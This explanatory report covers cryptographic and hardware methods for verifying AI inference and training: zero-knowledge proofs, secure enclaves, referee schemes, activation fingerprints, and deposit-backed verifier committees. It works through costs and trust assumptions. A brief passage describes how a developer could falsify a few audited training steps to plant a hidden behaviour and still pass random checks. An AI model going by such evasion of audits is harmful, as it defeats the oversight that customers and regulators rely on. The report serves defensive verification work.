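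Suppose a hospital pays a company to run a medical model whose weights are private. The hospital wants proof that every answer comes from the version its doctors tested.

The company first commits to the weights, often with a Merkle tree. It lengthens the list of weights with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one weight alters a large share of the longer list. It then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. That hash is the commitment, and the hospital keeps a copy. The company can later open the commitment at any position by revealing the entry there and the hashes that connect it to the commitment, which number about 30 for a list with a billion entries.

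FlashProve takes about 39 minutes on one H100 to commit to Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*). A company has to do this only once per model.

Next, the company rewrites the model's arithmetic in a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing gives another number in the set. The simplest kind consists of the remainders after division by a prime number. If the prime is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9, because 110 leaves a remainder of 9. The company scales fractions up to whole numbers, so 0.37 × 0.52 becomes 37 × 52 = 1,924, which stands for 0.1924. Real systems use much larger primes so that results like 1,924 stay below the prime and aren't replaced by their remainders.

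The company then runs the model on the hospital's question and records every intermediate value. Cryptographers call this record the witness. The rest of the proof shows that the witness follows the model's arithmetic from the question to the answer.

Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each number in a matrix product is a sum. A method called sumcheck lets a prover convince a verifier that the total of a long sum is correct without the verifier adding it up. A small example, with all arithmetic modulo 101, shows how it works.

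Suppose a table contains the numbers 3, 3, 5 and 6. The formula g(x,y) = 2x + xy + 3 produces them when x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover claims that they add up to 17.

1. The prover adds up the formula over both values of y, leaves x open as X, and sends the result, 5X + 6.
2. The verifier tries X = 0 and X = 1, which give 6 and 11, and confirms that 6 + 11 = 17. It then picks a random number, say X = 4, which gives 26.
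3. The prover now has to show that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 26. It leaves y open as Y and sends 11 + 4Y.
4. The verifier tries Y = 0 and Y = 1, which give 11 and 15, and confirms that 11 + 15 = 26. It picks another random number, say Y = 7, which gives 39.
5. The verifier works out g(4,7) = 8 + 28 + 3 = 39 and accepts the claim.

If the prover falsely claims that the sum is 20, it can't send 5X + 6, which gives 17. It has to send another line, such as 8X + 6, which gives 6 + 14 = 20. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at X = 0, so the prover still has a false claim to defend unless the verifier happens to pick 0. If the verifier picks X = 4, the prover has to show that the remaining sum is 38, when it is really 26. It might send 11 + 16Y, which passes the next check because 11 + 27 = 38. But at Y = 7 this line gives 123, or 22 modulo 101, which doesn't match the verifier's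 own value of 39 for g(4,7).

A prover who claims a false sum has at most a 1 in 101 chance of avoiding detection in each of the two rounds, so the total chance is at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. Many real systems use a prime nearly 80 digits long, which makes the chance negligible.

Sumcheck takes n rounds for a sum of 2ⁿ terms, so the verifier's work grows very slowly with the number of terms. The verifier also checks all the entries of a matrix product together. It picks random multipliers that combine the entries into one number, which would almost certainly be wrong if any entry were wrong, and the prover uses sumcheck to prove that number. Multiplying a 2,048-by-4,096 matrix by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes 34 billion multiplications, but the sumcheck has only 12 rounds. FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for each inference, according to 杨.

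Between matrix products, a model applies functions, such as exponentials, that are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. The prover handles these with a lookup table that lists every allowed input with its output. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone has a table of five rows for whole-number inputs from −2 to 2. If the model applied the function to −1, 2 and 2, the prover reports that it used the row for −1 once and the row for 2 twice.

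To test the prover's report, the prover and verifier turn every pair into a single number, and the verifier picks a random X. Each pair u that the model used adds 1/(X − u) to one total. Each row t of the table adds m/(X − t) to a second total, where m is the number of times the prover says the model used that row. The totals match if every pair came from the table. If the prover had included a false pair, such as −1 and 5, no row would add a matching fraction to the second total, and the totals would differ for almost every X.

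The checks work backwards through the network. Each one ends with a claim about a layer's inputs, which are the outputs of the layer before. The last remaining claims are about the question, which the hospital knows, and data that the company has committed to. In the toy example, the verifier could work out g(4,7) because it knew the formula. The hospital doesn't know the weights, so the company opens its commitment to prove the value instead.

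In practice, the company can produce the proof without exchanging all these messages with the hospital. It takes the verifier's "random" numbers from a hash of everything in the proof so far, so it can't simply choose convenient ones. It can attach a finished proof to each answer. A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, and an ordinary home processor can check it in 17 seconds.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a way to keep proofs small for very large models. The method splits a calculation into pieces, proves each piece, and merges the proofs until one remains. The size of the final proof and the time to check it stay constant, even for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

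A short proof isn't necessarily zero-knowledge. A value like the 39 in the example reveals a little about the table, so the prover has to mask such values with random numbers. Allen and colleagues note that people in cryptocurrency often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean only that a proof is short. The difference hardly matters when an open-weight model answers a public question, but a company with private weights needs a zero-knowledge proof to keep them secret.

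### Proofs of inference, training steps and training properties

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, sort existing systems by what they prove.

A proof of inference, such as the hospital's, shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. An early system, zkLLM, proved a single pass over a text. Language models produce one token at a time, so proving a long answer this way would require a new proof for each token, each over a longer text. DeepProve, a newer system, proves the whole answer at once.

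A proof of a training step shows that a developer calculated an update to the model correctly from committed data and weights. VeriLoRA produces such proofs for low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added weights. A developer can combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate for a whole training run.

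Other systems prove a property of the training without proving every calculation in it. VeriDP, for example, lets a developer show that it limited the influence of each person's record and added the promised amount of random noise, which protects the people in the data. zkLLMPoT lets a developer show that a finished model performs as well as claimed on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation this audit requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But the auditor doesn't learn which data or how much compute went into the model, so the audit would suit a buyer better than a regulator enforcing a limit on training.

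All of these are proofs about arithmetic. They don't show that a model is safe, or even that it is effectively as large as it seems, since a provider can choose weights that make a huge network compute the same function as a tiny one.

The proof also applies only to the exact arithmetic that the prover encoded. Developers usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at each step, so the last digits can depend on how a chip groups its calculations. Many provers first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. The company would then have to serve the converted model to the hospital, or prove that the difference between the two versions is too small to matter.

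### Why proofs are so slow

zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one 2,048-token pass of a 13-billion-weight model on an Nvidia A100, the chip generation before the H100. VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues compiled these figures, which the systems' developers reported.

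AI chips get their speed from multiplying short numbers, 8 or 16 bits long, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes at least 64 multiplications of 32-bit numbers. Until very recently, provers also did not use the special circuits that do most of the computation in AI.

The witness is also far larger than the model. To prove one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the model's weights at 16 bits each. This fits on one processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

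The prover has to commit to all this data, which means encoding and hashing it or doing slow calculations on elliptic curves. One hash-based scheme takes 463 seconds on a fast server processor to commit to 268 million numbers and prove the result.

Finally, the data for a proof has to fit in memory or move in and out of it. Xia and colleagues found that proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model needed about 45 gigabytes. That was too much for a 40-gigabyte A100 GPU, but an 80-gigabyte A100 finished the proof in 327 seconds.

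Tests reported in the zkLLM and VeriLoRA papers show how much proofs slow down a model. For one layer of a 7-billion-weight model, zkLLM took 341 times as long as the ordinary calculation with 1,024 tokens and 249 times as long with 2,048. For fine-tuning steps, VeriLoRA took 5,000 times as long with 64 tokens and 11,100 times as long with 2,048.

The last figure is eleven times the ratio that VeriLoRA's developers reported. Yet the proof took 253 seconds, close to the developers' own range, so most of the difference must come from how the two groups timed the ordinary step. People also quote the thousandfold figure loosely. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper examined in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, gives an overhead of about a thousand for a small network, but its own timings, 0.6 seconds for the proof and 0.008 seconds for the calculation, give a ratio of 75.

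Checking a VeriLoRA proof is also slow. It took about 40 seconds with 2,048 tokens, whereas the training step itself takes well under a second. An auditor who had the weights, the data and a suitable processor could repeat the step much faster than they could check the proof. VeriLoRA is therefore useful mainly when the developer wants to keep the weights or data secret.

Part of the proving time doesn't grow with the length of the text. Opening the commitment to the weights of the 7-billion-weight model took about 11.5 seconds for any length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. The whole proof took 38 seconds for 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048, so the time per token fell from 0.59 seconds to 0.12. A developer with enough work to fill each proof will spend less time per token than one with little to prove, which gives large developers a modest advantage.

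No single improvement would eliminate most of the proving time, because the slowest step depends on the proof system and the length of the text. Xia and colleagues made four software changes to zkLLM. Some sped up proving and others slowed it, and together they reduced the time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

One specialized chip design made sumcheck, a part of the proof, eight times faster, but the whole proof became at most 1.64 times faster because the commitments then took up most of the time. Only three of the twenty hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed had results for a neural network, and none had results for a language model. Proof methods also change so quickly that a chip designed for one may be obsolete before it ships.

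### How much faster inference proofs have become

Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) that tools such as zero-knowledge proofs "remain infeasible for use for large models". Within nine months, two systems had proved the output of large models faster than most people read.

Calcalistech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that Attestable, an Israeli start-up founded by three mathematicians, initially wants to help AI companies protect their models from theft. The company hopes to later let governments and large organisations prove to one another that they run AI systems as agreed.

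In August 2026 Attestable announced that it could prove the output of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens a second on one H100. According to noze, which quotes the company's technical post, the proofs were 4 to 8 megabytes and took less than a second to check. They show that the committed model produced the output with its matrix products rounded to 8-bit whole numbers, so they apply to a slightly altered version of the model. The text can be up to 16,000 tokens long, a sixteenth of what Gemma can handle. In the post, the company claims a high level of security but doesn't name the proof system, so outsiders can't assess that claim.

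FlashProve followed in November. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. FlashProve's work depends on the weights in use, so it avoids more than 95 percent of the calculation that using all the weights would require. It also keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to the processor in batches, because the H100 can't hold them all. A university with one H100 could therefore prove answers from a model that normally needs several to run.

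| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Reported proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over a text | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds per token | One A100 |
| DeepProve | A whole answer | 0.27 billion | 0.69–0.94 seconds per token | Server without an AI chip |
| Attestable | Inference | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token | One H100 |
| FlashProve | Inference | 400 billion (17 billion in use) | 0.009 seconds per token | One H100 |
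| zkLLMPoT | Performance on an auditor's input | 13 billion | 0.26 seconds per token | One A100 |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step | One A100 |

The systems behind these figures use different security levels and rounding methods, so small differences mean little. If Gemma uses all its weights for each token, FlashProve and Attestable's system handle almost the same number of weights per second, although FlashProve looks twice as fast. By that measure, both are about 50 times as fast as zkLLM. The change from an A100 to an H100 explains only a roughly threefold speedup, so better methods must account for most of the improvement.

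Mistakes in the software can make a proof worthless. Xia and colleagues could change the weights in the version of zkLLM they modified and the proof would still pass, because the code didn't connect the weights to the rest of the proof. Anthropic tried to rule out such errors in FlashProve by writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. These mathematical proofs make up about 95 percent of the project's published files, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote much of the work.

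Most readers would be satisfied with 110 tokens a second, but the company still pays for the processor. If proving multiplies the work by 70 to 95 times, the same processor could handle roughly 7,700 to 10,500 tokens a second without proofs. If an answer costs one cent to produce, its proof costs another 70 to 95 cents. A service that attached a 19 MB proof to each of a million answers a day would also have to send or store 19 terabytes daily.

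At these prices, proofs do little to help unknown providers compete with well-known ones, because customers can rely on a well-known provider's reputation without paying 70 times as much. For ordinary questions, customers would still be pushed toward well-known providers, but by price instead of trust. Proofs make more sense when a wrong or altered answer could do serious harm, such as in a medical diagnosis or a court case.

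Proving only some answers costs much less than proving all of them. A company could commit to all of its answers and let customers choose 1 percent of them at random for proof. This would add 70 to 95 percent to its costs. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 300 answers, it would have about a 5 percent chance of escaping detection.

Another option is to prove only part of each calculation. *NANOZK* produces a separate proof for each layer of a model, so a user can check only the most influential layers when proving all of them would be impractical. But a dishonest provider could cheat in the unchecked layers, and the system's developers acknowledge that full security requires checking every layer.

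### What a training proof would cost a poor and a rich developer

The overhead matters far more for training than for a single answer because training takes so much more computation. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 6×10²² FLOP in total. At a thousandfold overhead, proving every step would take as much machine time as a training run of 6×10²⁵ FLOP.

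If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training the model costs about $83,000 and proving the training costs about $83 million. A university with 1,000 H100s could train the model in two days but would need almost five years to generate the proof, while a company with 100,000 H100s could finish the proof in 17 days.

A rich developer could therefore prove the training of a small model, but not of its best one. A full proof of a 6×10²⁵ FLOP training run would take about 2.7 years on all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Any developer that volunteered to prove its training in full could train with only a thousandth of the compute that a competitor could use without proofs. A law requiring full proofs from everyone would remove this disadvantage but shut out nearly all universities and start-ups.

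The thousandfold figure may be too low for this purpose because it comes from fine-tuning, in which most of the weights never change and the developer can reuse the same commitment to them. In ordinary training, every weight changes at each step. However, inference proofs have improved quickly, and some of the same methods may work for training. If the overhead fell to 80-fold, close to FlashProve's, the proof in the example would cost $6.7 million, a small expense for a leading company but still far too much for most universities.

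Developers with little money can already afford to prove small amounts of fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues measured 327 seconds per step for a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take less than four days on one A100 and cover about two million tokens. A small company could use this to show a hospital that it had adapted a model with only the agreed data, without either of them handing over its secrets. The company would still depend on another developer for the original model.

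Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for frontier training. They point out that many rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but regulators have to rely on what developers report. In their proposal, as Xia and colleagues describe it, a developer would cryptographically commit to its calculations during training, and inspectors would observe the data passing between its machines. The hardware to do this at full network speed doesn't exist yet.

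Developers could commit to every training step and later prove only the steps that an auditor picked at random. Proving one step in a thousand at a thousandfold overhead would cost about as much as the training itself, or another $83,000 in the example, plus the cost of the commitments. A related system repeats the chosen steps inside a secure enclave instead of proving them. It slows fine-tuning by 11 to 36 percent and, with a 14-billion-weight model, stores at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

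Random checks of this kind are good at catching large deviations. A developer that falsified 5,000 steps would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing. But if it needed to falsify only ten steps, for instance to plant a small hidden behaviour, it would pass about 99 percent of the time.

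## Which cheaper checks exist, and what must their users trust?

A hospital that can't afford to pay 70 times the usual price for an answer with a zero-knowledge proof can check its AI provider in much cheaper ways. It can use a machine whose chips report which software they are running, hire a second provider to repeat the work, compare a small sample of the model's internal numbers, or have an auditor replay parts of the training. Depending on the check, the hospital has to trust a chip maker, trust that a participant is honest, or rely on a statistical threshold.

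### Attestation by a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs code its operator should be unable to read or change. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested one that combines Intel processors with Nvidia AI chips. The hospital would check such a machine before sending it any data:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
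2. The chips sign a report containing that fingerprint, with keys that Intel and Nvidia certify.
3. The hospital checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
4. If they match, the hospital sends its question to the enclave over an encrypted connection.

The signed report, called an attestation, establishes which model is running if the software also checks the model's weights against a published hash. It has no statistical error rate, because a signature is either valid or not, but a valid signature means little if someone has broken the chip's protection.

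Running in an enclave on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, well-configured inference lost 1 to 3 percent of its speed, and training lost 10 to 13 percent. Standard inference software lost 30 to 40 percent before tuning. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from encrypted communication between chips, not from the model's arithmetic. Each command to an AI chip took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that sent 181 commands one by one for each step of text generation, the enclave made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands reduced that to 1.04 times.

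The older H100 seems to lose more speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that an H100 produced 17.7 to 21.1 percent more tokens a second without the protection, depending on the model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of only 4 to 8 percent, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. All of these slowdowns are tiny compared with the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof. The benchmarks measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

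The hospital has to trust Intel and Nvidia to design the chips properly and guard the keys that certify them. It also has to trust the operator to some extent. Allen and colleagues describe a recurring problem with side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as how long a calculation takes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a machine could defeat the protections of several widely used enclaves.

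Attestation is weakest for unknown suppliers, who most need a substitute for reputation, because a stranger who rents out a machine at home can open it at any time. A large cloud company can guard its buildings and also has a reputation to lose.

### Repeated execution with a referee

A customer who doesn't trust the hardware can give the same job to two providers. If their results differ, a referee has to work out which one is wrong without redoing the whole job.

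*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for AI. Suppose two providers train the same model for 8,000 steps and end up with different weights.

1. Each provider sends the referee hashes of 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved every 400 steps. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ.
2. Both providers repeat the 400 steps before it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps before the first difference, saving every step. This reveals the first step on which they disagree.
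3. Each provider sends hashes of every operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
4. The referee checks the inputs to that operation, repeats it if necessary, and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The providers repeat only about 420 of the 8,000 steps. The referee may have to repeat one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the customer can act as referee.

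The method catches any incorrect calculation as long as one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. But if all the providers are dishonest, the customer may accept a wrong result, and no dispute begins if they all give the same one. Arun and colleagues warn that providers using the same data centre could also suffer related faults. Because five companies control so much of the world's compute, two providers with different names may not be very independent.

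### Why honest chips disagree

The referee's method assumes that honest providers get exactly the same result, but different chips often give different results because they round intermediate values and may add numbers in different orders.

In a common 16-bit format, for example, numbers close to 65,504 can only be multiples of 32. If a chip adds 65,504 and −65,504 and then adds 1, it gets 1. If it first adds −65,504 and 1, it rounds the result, −65,503, back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

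*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two Nvidia chips multiply the same short lists of numbers. The L40S gets 0 and the A100 gets 0.0020. Such differences can accumulate over billions of calculations. Even a difference in the last digit changes the hash of the output, so a referee could find a dispute between two honest providers.

Verde avoids this by making every chip add in the same order, which stops them from using their fastest methods. On an A100, running a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 98 percent longer, and fine-tuning it took 126 percent longer. With two providers, the customer therefore pays for about 4 times the ordinary machine time to run the model and 4.5 times to fine-tune it. On the T4, an older chip, training a model with 1 billion weights would take about 9.5 times the ordinary machine time.

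Those comparisons use 32-bit arithmetic, but developers commonly use shorter numbers to save time and memory, so the overhead is higher when measured against normal practice. Verde's software also worked only when each provider used a single AI chip, which ruled out large training runs.

With Hawkeye, the provider runs its chip normally, and an auditor then imitates that chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. In tests on three generations of Nvidia chips, Hawkeye reproduced every bit of large matrix multiplications. The method adds almost nothing to the provider's costs, but the auditor has to know which chip the provider used. Ordinary processors are also much slower at this arithmetic, so the method suits spot checks better than repeating a whole training run.

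Another check allows for small rounding differences. Allen and colleagues describe TAO, a system that sets an acceptable difference for each type of operation, based on tests across different chips. Badash and colleagues object that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes within such tolerances.

### Replaying saved checkpoints

Proof of learning checks training done by a single developer. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. An auditor selects the stretches between checkpoints where the weights changed most and repeats the training from the start of each. If the result is within a set tolerance of the developer's next checkpoint, that stretch passes. The method assumes that honest training changes the weights gradually, so a forged stretch would show an unusually large change.

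Replaying 1 percent of a run uses roughly 1 percent of the original training compute, which the auditor must supply. Storage can be a larger burden for the developer. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, and a common training method keeps another 64 gigabytes of running statistics, so a hundred complete checkpoints would fill 9.6 terabytes. The auditor also needs access to the weights and data, which the developer may want to keep secret.

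A looser tolerance lets more forgeries through, and a tighter one rejects more honest runs. Arun and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on proof of learning, and think it may be suitable only for low-value jobs. A developer that knows auditors look for large changes has a reason to make its forgeries look gradual. A related method tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on, but it also lacks a rigorous guarantee.

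### Fingerprints of a model's activations

Checking a single answer is easier than checking a training run. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for checking answers developed at Prime Intellect, a company that works on decentralised AI. The method uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing a text.

For every 32 tokens the model writes, the provider encodes the positions and values of the last layer's 128 largest activations in a 258-byte fingerprint. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. A validator later runs the question and the finished answer through the same model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This check is much faster than writing the answer because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

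Computers store these numbers in a form much like scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and a separate part for the digits. The validator accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the differences in the remaining digits are small on average.

In tests with several combinations of chips and software, honest providers had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding an instruction to the question, even a very short one telling the model to praise tacos, produced at least 67. Using a different model produced at least 125. The threshold of 38 separated honest from dishonest answers without errors. For a model with 13 billion weights, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

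The tests of different chips used 400 questions on each of three models. Even with no false alarms in 1,200 honest answers, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 400, although the gap between 28 and 38 is reassuring. A provider that designs its cheating around the test is a harder problem. TOPLOC can't detect a provider that has a small model write the answer, then runs that answer through the large model once to get a valid fingerprint. It also struggles to detect slight fine-tuning, minor changes to the instructions, and the use of 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

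The customer has to trust the threshold and whoever repeats the calculation. Anyone with a suitable chip can repeat the calculation for an open-weight model, but the developer of a private model would have to give the validator the model's weights.

Allen and colleagues describe a newer method that avoids repeating the whole calculation. The provider commits to its weights and all its activations. A verifier chooses a random output and traces a path back through the layers, checking the arithmetic at each one. The method adds only milliseconds and can catch a provider that substitutes a sufficiently different model. Security against a provider that invents the entire record remains an open problem.

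### VeriLLM and the problem of lazy verifiers

Somebody has to pay validators, and they can cheat too. If most answers are honest, a validator can save money by approving everything without checking. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this in a network of strangers who must all put down a deposit.

VeriLLM divides a model into blocks of layers and gives several machines a copy of each block. For each request:

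1. A scheduler uses publicly checkable random numbers to choose one machine per block to run the model and several others to verify its work.
2. The machines running the model produce the answer and commit to their activations.
3. The verifiers run the finished text through their own copies and commit to their results.
4. The scheduler then picks random positions, and the verifiers reveal their numbers there. A program on a blockchain compares these with the original activations.
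5. The verifiers vote on the answer. The provider loses money if they reject it, and so do verifiers who disagree with the majority.

A verifier that skips the work must commit before it learns which positions it has to reveal, so it can't easily invent numbers that match. Requests to answer and requests to verify also look the same, which makes it harder for a machine to work correctly only when it is being checked.

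VeriLLM's experiments used ten machines, including Apple computers and machines with Nvidia chips. One test compared 1,024 activations from a model with 7 billion weights. When an Apple and an Nvidia machine both ran the full model, 30 exponents differed. When the Nvidia machine secretly ran a compressed version, 170 differed. VeriLLM allows up to 5 percent of exponents to differ, or about 51 in this test. With this limit and three other thresholds, it caught 99.85 percent of attacks but rejected 1.9 percent of honest runs. Lowering the exponent limit to 2 percent caught 99.97 percent of attacks but rejected 5.2 percent of honest runs.

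VeriLLM's false-alarm rate of 1.9 percent is a serious problem if cheating is rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers are dishonest, VeriLLM will catch nearly all of them but also reject about 188 honest ones, which is almost two-thirds of all the answers it rejects.

A rejected provider can therefore appeal to a larger group of verifiers. In Wang and colleagues' example, a provider loses 2 units if it accepts the rejection. If it appeals, it gains 6 if it wins and loses 10 if it doesn't. An appeal is worthwhile if the chance of winning is more than half, which should be true for honest providers if most verifiers in the network are honest.

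The second group may have to be large. Under the paper's formula, it needs 231 verifiers to make the right decision at least 99 percent of the time if 60 percent of verifiers are honest, or 26 if 80 percent are honest. Appeals help less if the provider's chip rounds differently from most of the verifiers' chips, because a larger group could make the same mistake.

VeriLLM's appeals depend on an honest majority across the network, but the paper states elsewhere that one honest verifier per job is enough. That verifier might have to produce a zero-knowledge proof of any error it finds, which would bring back the heavy computation VeriLLM is meant to avoid.

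Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at about 1 percent of inference, but in their own timings it took 3.5 percent of a 1.37-second request. Blockchain fees add about $0.0032, which at $2 an hour would rent an H100 for almost six seconds, more than four times as long as the request took. For short answers from small models, recording the check could therefore cost more than producing the answer.

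### How large a deposit has to be

Deposits can also reduce the need to repeat every job. One provider posts a result with a deposit, and others have a limited time to challenge it, an arrangement that blockchain developers call optimistic. This requires little extra computation when nobody cheats, but somebody still has to check results often enough to make cheating risky.

Suppose a provider saves c by cheating on a job, a check takes place with probability p, and a provider caught cheating loses its deposit S and saves nothing. The cheat gains c with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay on average if:

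pS > (1 − p)c

If c is $10 and p is 1 percent, 0.01 × S must be more than 0.99 × $10, so S must exceed $990. Checking 10 percent of jobs would lower this threshold to $90 but require ten times as many checks.

This calculation assumes a separate deposit for each job. If a provider cheats on 500 jobs before anyone checks them, it will almost certainly get caught, but it will still save about $4,950 on the jobs that nobody checks, so a single $990 deposit wouldn't deter it. Separate deposits for all 500 jobs would tie up $495,000, which favours providers with plenty of capital.

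A provider may also gain far more from cheating than it saves in computing costs. If secretly changing one answer were worth $1 million to the provider, and the chance of a check were 1 percent, it would take a deposit of $99 million to deter the change. Deposits are therefore better at deterring providers who want to save money than those who want to influence a particular decision.

Honest providers also need some protection from false alarms. At VeriLLM's false-alarm rate of 1.9 percent, an honest provider with a $990 deposit and a 1 percent chance of being checked would lose an average of 19 cents per job if it could not appeal.

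### Comparing the checks

The choice of check depends as much on whether the weights are private as on cost. A company can use an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof without sharing its weights. The other checks usually require another party to run the model, so they suit open-weight models much better. For a private model, an enclave is the cheapest strong check, provided the customer trusts the chip makers and whoever has physical access to the machine.

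| Check | Extra cost | Strength | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 70–95 times the cost of inference with FlashProve; about 1,000 times or more for training | Catches any departure from the stated computation | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| Secure enclave | About 1–21% for tuned inference, 10–13% for training on B200 chips | Catches changed software and protects private data, unless someone breaks the chip's protection | The chip makers and anyone with physical access |
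| Two providers and a referee (Verde) | About 4–4.5 times the ordinary machine time in total for an 8-billion-weight model | Catches any wrong result if one provider is honest | One honest provider |
| Activation fingerprint (TOPLOC) | 0.26 milliseconds per token, plus 81 milliseconds per check | No errors in tests, but misses subtle changes and answers written by a smaller model | A statistical threshold and the validator |
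| Committee with deposits (VeriLLM) | 3.5% of the request time, plus about $0.0032 in fees | Caught 99.85% of attacks and rejected 1.9% of honest runs | An honest majority of verifiers and statistical thresholds |
| Replay of checkpoints (proof of learning) | Storage for checkpoints, plus the cost of each replayed stretch | Can expose crude forgeries, but practical attacks exist | A statistical threshold and the auditor |

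## Can scattered computers, checked by verification, rival the leading developers?

Many people own a few good chips, but hardly anyone owns enough to train a frontier model. Supporters of pooling these chips want their owners to train one together over the internet, relying on checks of each contribution instead of a trusted company. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this decentralised training. It uses "distributed training" for a run that a single company spreads across several of its own data centres.

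By March 2026, a network of this kind had trained a model with 72 billion weights that performed about as well as a leading open-weight model from 2023. Engineers have solved much of the problem of training over slow connections, but no network has had nearly as much compute as a leading developer.

### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

In ordinary training, many chips each process part of a batch of text and work out how every weight should change. They combine these changes, called gradients, before starting the next batch. The links inside a data centre are fast enough for this, but home connections are not.

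Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the exchange would take at 60 megabits a second, a typical household upload speed. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so each computer would have to send 671 billion 32-bit gradients and receive as many back. Transferring these 43 trillion bits would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training needed roughly 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Adding computers would not help, because each one would still have to exchange a full set of gradients.

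Home computers also join and leave the network. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Meta could replace a faulty chip and restart from a saved copy of the model, but a volunteer network that restarted whenever somebody left would make little progress.

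### How to train with less communication

One solution is to exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each computer trains its own copy of the model on many batches before the computers average their changes. DiLoCo's developers found that computers could process up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the example above, that would cut the 5,000 years to ten.

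Training becomes less efficient as it is spread across more computers. Epoch AI reports that going from one computer to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If each further eightfold increase caused the same proportional loss, 10,000 computers would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

Another solution is to send less each time. Using 4 bits for each number instead of 32 would cut the ten years to about 15 months. SparseLoCo, the method used to train the 72-billion-weight model, sends even less. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced it, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the settings for the large run. Each computer divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It uses 2 bits for the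 size of each number and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. It adds whatever it left out to its next update, so small changes can build up until they are large enough to send.

With either method, every participant needs a copy of the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes, far more than a gaming card can hold. The start-up Pluralis Research instead divides the model among machines. Each machine holds a few layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the results on.

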